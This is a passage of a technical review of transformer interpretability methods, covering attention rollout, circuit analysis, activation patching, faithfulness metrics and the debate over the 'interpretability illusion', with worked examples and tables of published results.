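Multiplying these matrices from the top layer down to the first gives a share for every input token. Suppose that a text has two tokens. In layer 1, the first token attends (0.9, 0.1) and the second (0.8, 0.2). In layer 2, the second token attends (0.1, 0.9), so it seems to rely almost entirely on itself. After the adjustment, its row in layer 2 is (0.05, 0.95), and the rows in layer 1 are (0.95, 0.05) and (0.4, 0.6). Rollout gives

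0.05 × (0.95, 0.05) + 0.95 × (0.4, 0.6) ≈ (0.43, 0.57)

The first token's share is 43%, not 10%, because the second token's vector had already absorbed much of it.

Their second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each input token to the position of interest. In the example it gives 0.45 and 0.65. Flow values need not add up to 1.

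Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether a sentence's next verb should be singular or plural. They used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each method with input gradients and with the effect of blanking out a token, over 2,000 sentences. They also made the comparison on 100 sentences using DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, already trained to classify sentiment.

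| Comparison | Raw weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanking out, first layer | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Blanking out, last layer | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Input gradients, last layer | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT, input gradients, last layer | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

In the last layer of the small model, rollout and flow do much better than raw weights, but the first layer's raw weights do nearly as well as either without any extra calculation. The first layer's heads attend to vectors that have not yet mixed, so this result is consistent with the closer agreement that Jain and Wallace found for their non-mixing encoder. On DistilBERT, none of the methods agrees with gradients closely enough to be useful.

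Rollout also shares several problems with raw weights. It ignores the size and direction of the vectors, treats all heads alike, leaves out the MLPs, and can't show that a token counted against the prediction. Abnar and Zuidema themselves urge caution because of their simplifying assumptions. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) adds that they tested the methods only against scores derived from the model itself and compared them only with raw attention. It proposes a method that uses gradients and produces a separate heatmap for each class.

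Rollout is still in use. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to transformers that predict a single number, but explains that words like "influence" refer to the rollout calculation, not to exactly what happens to the hidden states. This is sensible as long as readers notice the definition.

### Where a head attends and what it moves

Vector lengths, effective attention and rollout were all attempts to get better token scores from the weights. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic instead wanted to work out the algorithm that a model runs. To keep the problem manageable, they studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs.

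They separate each head into two parts. Write W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O for the matrices that produce the query, the key, the value and the output:

- The **QK circuit**, W_Qᵀ W_K, takes the vectors at two positions and gives the score for attention from one to the other. It determines where the head attends.
- The **OV circuit**, W_O W_V, turns the vector at the attended position into what the head adds. It determines what the head moves.

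In a one-layer model, the QK and OV circuits can both be expressed in terms of tokens. For example, a head's QK circuit may make *in* and *at* attend back to an earlier *keep*, while its OV circuit raises the scores of *mind* and *bay* as next tokens whenever the head attends to *keep*. This helps the model predict *keep … in mind* and *keep … at bay*. But the OV circuit has no information about which token is attending, so the head also raises the scores of *keep … in bay* and *keep … at mind*. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind. The attention weight from *in* to *keep* is the same whether the head promotes *mind*, *bay* or something unrelated.

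"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" suggests a thought experiment that became standard practice. One runs the model once to record all its attention weights, then runs it again with the weights fixed at those values. If the model has no MLPs and one ignores the rescaling step, the output scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so one can divide them exactly among the paths through the model. The second run does not show why the weights have those values, which requires studying the QK circuits separately.

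Elhage and colleagues call the criticism of naive readings of attention weights "an important line of work", and also cite a dissenting paper. They offer their framework as a way to tell when attention patterns mislead in models without MLPs. A head's pattern is straightforward to interpret when the head acts on its own, they say, but misleading when heads in different layers work together. An earlier head can affect a later head's queries, keys or values, which they call Q-, K- and V-composition.

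This goes further than the 2019 papers, which showed that weights could mislead but didn't explain in detail when. Still, even a head acting alone can put a large weight on a tiny vector. Elhage and colleagues account for this by mostly displaying weights multiplied by the length of the value vector, and they remark that heads use some tokens as a default "resting position". They write that Kobayashi and colleagues had "also" recently introduced this display, which suggests that the two groups developed it independently. The criticism of attention weights appears only in their survey of earlier research, so their framework probably owes more to the wish to reverse-engineer models than to the dispute over attention as explanation.

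### Induction heads

The best example of an attention pattern within a tested explanation is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in their two-layer models. It looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever came next will come next again. Take a text that mentions *Aunt Sally* and later continues with *Aunt*:

1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it. At *Sally*, it adds the information that the previous token was *Aunt*.
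2. At the second *Aunt*, the induction head in the second layer computes a query for positions whose previous token was *Aunt*. The key at *Sally* matches, so *Sally* gets most of the weight.
3. The head's OV circuit copies, which means that it raises the score of the token it attends to. The model predicts *Sally*.

The induction head's attention pattern shows which earlier token the model predicts will recur. But a heatmap of it would not show that *Sally* matched because it followed the first *Aunt*. A heatmap of the first-layer head would show only that each token attends to the one before it, which looks trivial.

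Gradients may miss the first *Aunt* too. Elhage and colleagues point out that when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, softmax is nearly flat, so small changes to the key barely change the weight. Jain and Wallace's gradient score, which held the weights fixed, would leave out the key's effect on the weight entirely. So a saliency method can fail here because of how attention works, which complicates Bastings and Filippova's advice to use such methods.

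Elhage and colleagues also tested the heads on sequences of random tokens, repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places. Random text is unlike anything in the training data. That is a problem for erasure tests, but it helps here because knowledge of which words usually follow one another could not have produced the result.

They also examined the matrices without any text. If a matrix maps a group of tokens to higher scores for the same group, it has a positive eigenvalue, the factor by which it stretches that group's direction. For the induction heads, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive both for the OV circuit (copying) and for the part of the QK circuit that runs through the previous-token head (matching). They had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, which did not guarantee positive eigenvalues, so the check was not circular. They did not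 treat the result as proof, because some matrices with positive eigenvalues don't copy in every sense.

The account later needed a correction because a software bug had hidden some of the composition between heads. Two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The three steps still describe the simplest version of the mechanism, but not all of it in the model studied.

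### Attribution graphs with fixed attention

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic later applied the idea of fixing attention weights to large models. They replaced a model's MLPs with a relative of the sparse autoencoder that writes the MLPs' output as a sum of a few interpretable features. They then drew an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are tokens, active features and possible outputs, and its edges show how much each node adds to another. To make these effects linear, they fixed the attention weights at their recorded values. The graph therefore shows what information moved between positions but not why the heads moved it.

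They write that this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. For the *Aunt Sally* prompt, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, shows only that the model predicted *Sally* because *Sally* appeared earlier. They admit that one could see this as a step backwards from what researchers had already worked out for two-layer models.

The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer B back to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945, the option beside that letter, was correct.

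These graphs handle value vectors much better than a heatmap does, because each edge measures the effect on a particular feature. But they hold the attention weights constant, so anyone who reads one as a full explanation treats the weights as given, as readers of heatmaps did. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds such graphs for an image generator, still holds the weights constant and leaves why the model attends where it does to future work.

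### Explaining the attention patterns themselves

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), published by the same group four months after *Circuit Tracing*, fills part of the gap that paper left. Its method uses the fact that an attention score, before softmax, is a product of the vectors at two positions. If a sparse autoencoder decomposes each vector into a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from the attending position and one from the attended position, plus terms for bias and reconstruction error. One can then list the pairs that contributed most.

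To find out which heads to look at, they calculate how much each head contributes to an edge between a source feature s and a target feature t:

aₛ aₜ × (vₜ · O V vₛ) × α

Here aₛ and aₜ are the strengths of the features, vₛ and vₜ are their directions, O V is the head's OV circuit, and α is the attention weight between the two positions. The weight's contribution depends on what the head moves and what the target responds to, just as each weight in the last column of the *what a waste* table was multiplied by a word's effect on the output.

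On the *Aunt Sally* prompt, the heads that matter search both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at *Sally*, but only where it affects the attention scores of a chosen set of heads. The model stopped repeating *Sally* and predicted common names for aunts. On the multiple-choice question, the heads respond to "correct answer" features. Weakening these features at B and adding them at A or C changed the model's answer to match.

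Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the decisive information comes from *banana*, but one set of heads attends to that word when the colour fits and another set when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the features that feed these heads' queries moved attention from the first set to the second and flipped the answer. A heatmap averaged over heads could highlight *banana* in both cases without showing that the answer depended on which heads were attending to it.

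These are case studies, and Kamath and colleagues describe several gaps in them. An attention weight depends on the scores at every position, because softmax normalizes across them, but their method explains each score separately. Finding out why a head did *not* attend elsewhere still takes manual inspection. They did not analyze positional information in the *Aunt Sally* case, and reconstruction errors hid how the model arrived at the "correct answer" features. They also caution that a head may play other roles on other prompts.

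Another approach is to change the model so that there is less to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues training a model until most of its attention weights have no effect. Across ten attribution graphs, accounting for 90% of the attribution took on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the ordinary GPT-2. These graphs describe the retrained model, and separate evidence is needed to show that the original works the same way.

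Two ICML 2026 papers study models without modifying them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* looks for the small parts of the vectors that cause a head to attend from one token to another, using a single run of the model. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space of queries and keys into interpretable components, on the grounds that researchers still lack tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token.

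### Removing whole heads

Researchers can also test a head by removing it, without looking at its weights. In their review of this research, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue that removing heads gives stronger evidence than looking at attention patterns, which they treat as a source of hypotheses. They report that Michel and colleagues (2019) set the output of each of BERT's 144 heads to zero in turn and found that most contributed little. The heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important.

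Research on head removal and the dispute over attention developed at least partly in parallel, although Kadem and Zheng present head removal as the dispute's outcome. They write that Michel and colleagues applied Jacovi and Goldberg's criteria, but Jacovi and Goldberg's paper came out a year after Michel and colleagues'. They also credit Jacovi and Goldberg with the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, which came from DeYoung and colleagues.

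Removing heads has its own difficulties, which Kadem and Zheng discuss. If two heads do the same job, removing only one changes little, so each looks unimportant. Similarly, Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of all heads to change the *Aunt Sally* prediction, probably because later heads compensated for the altered ones. When they fixed the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. Setting a head to zero also raises the same out-of-distribution problem as erasing words, so some researchers substitute the head's average output or use activation patching.

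## Testing explanations by intervention in mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability now usually test an explanation by removing or replacing part of a model and observing how the output changes. Jain and Wallace tested attention weights this way in 2019, and mechanistic interpretability has since run into many of the same problems. Some researchers in the field drew on the attention dispute, while others seem to have reached similar ideas independently.

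### What the field inherited

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how two communities came to study language models separately. (Wiegreffe later worked on mechanisms in transformers.) Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 while studying image models. He wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency maps, which were losing credibility after tests such as those by Adebayo and colleagues. So the field began partly as a reaction to doubtful heatmaps of images, not of attention weights.

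When Olah and others moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021, NLP researchers had been studying such models for years. Many people in the new community came from outside NLP, often because they worried about dangers from AI, and until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs and forums. NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing methods. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports this complaint and the newcomers' reply that detailed accounts of mechanisms gave deeper insight.

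The attention papers directly influenced some of this work. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, cite Jain and Wallace as evidence that explanations can easily mislead, and say they developed criteria for circuits to remedy this. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, adopt Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Wiegreffe and Martin Tutek, who had tested attention with uniform weights, are co-authors of *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic methods.

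Wang and colleagues use criteria close to the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores of DeYoung and colleagues, but cite neither that paper nor Jacovi and Goldberg's. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, list earlier cases in which interpretability methods misled people, and none of them concerns attention weights.

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the first use of activation patching on neural networks to two 2020 papers, by Vig and colleagues and by Geiger and colleagues, both of which studied language. So mechanistic interpretability inherited this method from NLP, but not from the attention dispute. Vig and colleagues took the idea from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for finding which intermediate steps carry an effect. Neel Nanda's popular guide to mechanistic interpretability, however, credited a 2022 paper with the method.

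Kadem and Zheng credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with arguing that causal intervention was necessary. But Wiegreffe and Pinter mainly objected to an intervention, in which Jain and Wallace substituted different attention weights.

### Activation patching

An activation is an internal value that a model computes for a particular input, such as the output of an attention head. Makelov and colleagues explain activation patching with a model that knows where famous landmarks are:

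1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with *Paris*, and store the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one. Everything after it computes as usual.
3. Check the answer. If it is now *Paris* instead of *Rome*, the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

Researchers repeat this for each component they suspect. They often measure the logit difference instead of checking whether the answer changes. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The difference between two answers' logits shows how strongly the model favors one over the other.

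The second prompt determines which components patching can identify. Both prompts above ask for a place, so a component that detects that request has much the same activation in both runs, and patching it has little effect. Mueller and colleagues therefore say that the second prompt largely defines the task.

They also repeat the common argument that patching only sets a component to values it would actually take. Serrano and Smith's zeros and Jain and Wallace's optimised weights did not meet this condition.

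### A circuit for picking the right name

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is *Mary*, the indirect object, so they call the task indirect object identification (IOI). Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

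Wang et al. (2022) used path patching, a variant of activation patching, to find the circuit GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification. They took a head's activation from a sentence with three unrelated names and let it affect only one later part of the model, while everything else received the head's normal activation. If the logit difference changed a lot, that connection mattered. They started with the heads that affect the output directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on. The circuit they found has 26 heads in seven groups.

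| Heads | Position and main target of attention | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | From the word after the first *John* to *John* | Record which word came before |
| Duplicate token | From the second *John* to the first | Signal that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction | From the second *John* to the word after the first | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | From the last word to the second *John* | Steer the name movers away from *John* |
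| Name mover | From the last word to *Mary* | Raise the logit of *Mary* |
| Negative name mover | From the last word to *Mary* | Lower the logit of *Mary* |
| Backup name mover | Varies | Take over if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues used attention weights to form hypotheses, which they then tested. The name mover heads gave *Mary* an average weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copy the name they attend to. To check this, they calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

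The negative name movers show why this check was necessary. Like the name movers, they attend to *Mary*, but they write in the opposite direction, so an attention heatmap would highlight the same word for a head that supports the answer and a head that opposes it. Wang and colleagues guess that the negative heads hedge the model's predictions.

They also explained what causes some of the attention. When they patched the connection from the four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers shifted attention from *Mary* to the first *John*. They did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and they studied the MLPs only briefly.

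When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. They suspect this results from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the model and so may train it to work without them.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the whole circuit, they removed everything outside it and measured what was left. Removing a head here means replacing its activation with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves information about grammar but not about which name is repeated. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. They set three criteria:

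- **Faithfulness.** F(C) should be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.
- **Completeness.** If one removes any set of heads K from both the circuit and the model, the two should still perform alike, so |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every K.
- **Minimality.** For every head in the circuit, there should be some set K such that, once K is gone, removing the head as well changes F considerably.

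Their example for completeness is a model with two separate circuits, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. An explanation that includes only one of them would pass the faithfulness test. But it would fail the completeness test, because the other circuit would still work after the first was removed from the model.

There are too many sets K to test them all. The gaps were small for random sets and for whole groups of heads, but when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst set by adding one head at a time, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. They acknowledge that the circuit therefore fails this criterion. In the minimality test, every head could change the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, but some changed it by little more than that.

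They also compared the circuit with a simpler one that leaves out the backup and negative name movers, among others. The simpler circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, against 0.46 for the full circuit, but did much worse on completeness with random sets. So a circuit can score better on faithfulness by leaving out parts that the model uses.

Wang and colleagues use "faithfulness" more narrowly than Jacovi and Goldberg do, measuring only whether the circuit's output is similar to the full model's on average. This is closest to DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency, applied to heads instead of words. Comprehensiveness, which measures how well the model does without the parts the explanation names, is close to the special case of completeness in which K is the whole circuit. Completeness is stricter because it must hold for every subset of the circuit.

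Requiring completeness also means taking a side in the earlier dispute over exclusivity. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted an explanation that might be one of several, but Wang and colleagues require one that includes every mechanism the model uses for the task. They did not test whether a different circuit could satisfy the criteria equally well.

Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to predict a mistake, which the papers in the attention dispute did not do. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating *Mary* should make it choose the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence that mentions *Mary* again made GPT-2 small rank the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Adding a sentence that mentions *John* again had no such effect (0.4%), so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that these examples could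 have been found without the circuit, but the prediction still tested their explanation because it could have failed.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues tested how much the 87% depends on the way Wang and colleagues measured it. They identify six choices that a researcher has to make:

- the size of the parts, such as whole heads or single neurons;
- whether to remove parts (nodes) or the connections between them (edges);
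- what to put in place of the removed activation, such as zeros, an average or a value from another prompt;
- whether to do this at every position in the text or only at some;
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

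With other reasonable choices, the score of the IOI circuit could exceed 100% or fall below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit gives the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model does, and a negative score means it ranks the wrong name higher. Removing connections instead of heads raised the score substantially. Replacing the removed activations with values from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and removal at every position gave lower scores than removal only at specified positions. Removing connections at the positions Wang and colleagues specify, which best matches their own description of the circuit, gave a median score well over 100%.

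A circuit's score even depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, so the circuit scores 89% of the model's logit difference. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by calculating the percentages first.

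Scores also varied greatly between prompts, with some outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit thus matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

They found the same sensitivity in two other published circuits, one of which recalls which sport an athlete plays. When they replaced activations with ones from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, this circuit's accuracy was 0%, although guessing among three sports would give 33%. The replacement had added evidence for a wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. They point out that the people who studied this circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, not to find a complete circuit, so the result does not refute their work.

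Even in a model with a known algorithm, the correct circuit can depend on how researchers intervene, so measurement error is not the only reason that results differ. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from code rather than trained. One of its connections carries only information about word positions. Setting its value to zero destroys this information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Replacing its value with the value from another prompt changes nothing, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection can be left out. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make errors when researchers graded them against the circuit that includes this connection, but the versions that scored connections perfectly recovered the circuit that leaves it out.

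Miller and colleagues conclude that the task being studied depends on how one removes parts of the model. They suggest replacing activations with zeros to include the mechanism that decides the next word should be a name, and with averages to take that mechanism for granted and study only the choice of name. Shanklin and colleagues later made much the same point about word importance scores.

This weakens the 87% figure as evidence much more than it weakens the account of individual heads. For example, Wang and colleagues tested the name movers' copying without removing any part of the model.

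### Fixing the choices in a benchmark

Mueller and colleagues responded to this variety by fixing many of the choices in advance. Their benchmark has four tasks, including IOI, and each prompt comes with set counterfactual prompts to take activations from. They define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

m is a logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything removed. They calculate f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and report two scores. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of f, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers can do better than the full network, which improves its performance ratio but worsens its circuit-model distance.

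The table shows the distance for IOI in GPT-2 small. It also shows each method's AUROC for ranking connections in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method | Distance, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | AUROC, known circuit (higher is better) |
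|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Gradient approximation of patching, values from paired prompts | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Gradient approximation of patching, average values | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Similarity between vectors, no intervention | 0.42 | 0.71 |

Jain and Wallace's experiments lacked a random baseline. Compared with one here, the method without interventions does better on GPT-2 small but worse on the same task in two larger models.

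Patching each connection separately did best on GPT-2 small but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples because the method is slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. The two results come from different models, so they don't contradict each other outright, but a good distance score doesn't prove that a method has found the right connections.

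They also explain why values from paired prompts did better than averages on GPT-2 small. The benchmark removes connections by substituting values from paired prompts, so the method was scored on the same kind of removal it used. A benchmark makes methods comparable, but Miller and colleagues' question about which kind of removal suits a given claim remains open.

The best method overall on both scores approximated patching with integrated gradients, one of the saliency methods that Bastings and Filippova discussed in 2020. The two approaches have thus moved closer together, although Olah coined "mechanistic" partly to distance circuits from saliency.

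A second track of the benchmark tests whether researchers can find a given concept inside a model. For example, computing 17 + 25 requires carrying a one. If a set of features represents the carry, replacing their values with those from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such replacements that produce the predicted answer.

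Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in a model's activations by training on the desired effect, did best on average. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary entries of the activation vectors. On easy science questions, for example, DAS averaged 76% at finding where Gemma-2, a Google model, represents the position of the right answer, while ordinary entries averaged 63% and sparse autoencoder features 54%.

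*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects helped find circuits, and methods with nonlinear functions were substantially better at finding concepts. More flexible methods need more careful checking because a method trained to change the output might create the effect it is supposed to find.

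### Patching through an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues had raised this worry about DAS in 2023. Instead of replacing a whole activation, DAS replaces only its component along one direction v. If p is the length of an activation's projection onto v, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

new activation = act_B + (p_A − p_B) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show what can go wrong with subspace activation patching, using a network that copies its input. From an input x, the network computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), then multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 respectively and adds the results to get its output. Only the third value carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant.

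When x = 1, patching the third value from a run with an input of 5 gives hidden values of (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching instead along the direction halfway between the first two values, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 again. This second patch uses the difference in the disconnected first value to switch on the dormant second value. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that this direction carries the input, but in normal runs the input reaches the output only through the third value.

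Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used DAS to find a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, both in an MLP layer to which Wang and colleagues had attributed no significant role and in the residual stream at the same depth. To check a direction, they removed its disconnected part and patched along the rest.

| Patched | Average fall in logit difference | Answers switched to the other name |
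|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Makelov and colleagues found that patching one direction within an MLP layer cut the logit difference by almost half, even though patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when they removed the part of it that is causally disconnected from the model's output. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test. They call the MLP result an interpretability illusion and treat the residual stream result as a success.

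They expect such directions to exist in any MLP layer that lies between two components exchanging information. At least three quarters of the dimensions in GPT-2 small's MLP activations are disconnected, so these directions have many dimensions to draw on. They find it implausible that all these layers represent the information. If they are right, finding such a direction is very weak evidence that its layer represents the information.

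They connect this to methods that edit a model's knowledge by changing its weights. Such edits can work in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, and the dormant pathway could explain why.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these cases as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that the directions in which activations vary need not match the directions that later layers read.

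Wu and colleagues first apply the test to the toy network. Makelov and colleagues consider the third hidden value the genuine direction, but it too has a disconnected part. When Wu and colleagues remove that part, patching gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the genuine direction.

This calculation depends on Wu and colleagues patching along the remaining part at its reduced length, although a direction patch normally uses a vector of length 1. They note that Makelov and colleagues' code does rescale the vector, and expect that this would make the result worse. In fact the output is then exactly 5, because the toy network's output depends only on the projection of the hidden values onto (0, 2, 1), and the patch replaces that projection. Patching along the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, for the same reason. The test therefore can't tell the two directions apart in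 the toy network, so Wu and colleagues have a point, though not for the reason they give. Makelov and colleagues say that the labels are artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden values would swap the roles, but that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix different components.

The other objections concern the experiments:

- **Size of the effect.** Only 4.2% of answers switched, and Wu and colleagues regard that as a failure to find anything. They warn that a logit difference can fall by 50% while the model's probability for the right name only moves from 0.505 to 0.5025.
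- **Training on one example.** In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues expect this to produce a direction that inserts the answer it was trained on and works for no other facts. They say one should train on many examples and test on different ones.

The objection to training on one example is convincing, but it applies only to the second experiment. The objection about effect size is weaker than it looks. The model's logit difference on IOI was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Reducing that difference by 46.7% would lower the odds to about 6 to 1, a much bigger change than in the hypothetical case. Makelov and colleagues also argue that several components often contribute to the same task, so three with effects this large could together change the answer.

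Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and got nearly the same accuracies as the original, 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP layer. They conclude that the layer carries hardly any information about name order. Makelov and colleagues agree that the model doesn't use the layer for this. The two groups disagree about whether the partial effect of the patch is a warning about DAS or just a poor result that a stricter measure would have screened out.

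### How this compares with the attention dispute

Both disputes were partly about the meaning of a word, "explanation" in one and "illusion" in the other. Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss both words as examples of terms that interpretability researchers use in different senses. In each dispute, the critics largely reproduced the original numbers but objected to a measure (rank correlation in one, the fall in logit difference in the other). They also thanked the researchers they criticised, and Wu and colleagues called the work "extremely valuable".

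Both defenders and critics of explanations have objected that an intervention makes a model operate abnormally. In 2019, Jain and Wallace substituted attention weights to cast doubt on an explanation, and its defenders replied that the model would never compute such weights. In 2023, researchers used DAS, which substitutes activations, to support an explanation, and critics objected that the model never computes those activations. People can evidently raise this objection against any intervention whose result they doubt, so it needs its own evidence. Makelov and colleagues provided some by removing the disconnected part and measuring what was left.

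They could also compare their result with the mechanism that Wang and colleagues had already traced for this task. Nobody had a similar account of the LSTM classifiers. The comparison still depends on interventions, though, because Wang and colleagues found their circuit by path patching, and their evidence that the MLP layer was unimportant came from replacing its activations.

The copying network also shows the limits of the argument that patching uses only values a component would really take. The argument holds when one replaces all three hidden values, because the result, (5, 0, 5), is what the network computes for an input of 5. It fails for the patch along a direction, which gives (3, 2, 1), because the network's second hidden value is always 0.

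Even a whole-component patch combines values from two prompts, and later parts of the model may respond in a way they otherwise wouldn't. For example, the backup name movers in GPT-2 small don't normally copy *Mary* to the output, but they do when the name movers are removed. An experiment that removes the name movers therefore partly measures this compensation.

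## Baselines and rival explanations in mechanistic interpretability

In their 2019 rebuttal, Wiegreffe and Pinter added a baseline with equal attention weights, retrained the classifier with other random seeds, and trained a rival model to use different attention weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have since run versions of all three controls, mostly on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features in a model's activations.

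### Random networks and random labels

Later controls are based on two older ones, one of which is Adebayo and colleagues' comparison of saliency maps from trained and randomised image models.

The other control concerns probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations to find out what information the activations contain. If a probe accurately predicts each word's part of speech, the activations may encode parts of speech, or the probe may itself have learned the task from its training examples. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task to tell these apart. Researchers give each word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real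 task minus its accuracy on the control task. Even an accurate probe is poor evidence about the model if its selectivity is low.

### How researchers score a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector of activations h and computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z has one entry per feature. There are many more features than entries in h, but f sets nearly all of them to zero. Each feature has its own direction, a column of W_dec. If only two features are active, with strengths 3 and 1, the reconstruction ĥ is three times the first feature's direction plus the second's, plus the constant b_dec. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. The older ReLU design, named after its function f, keeps most features at zero by penalizing the sum of their strengths. The TopK design keeps only the k strongest features.

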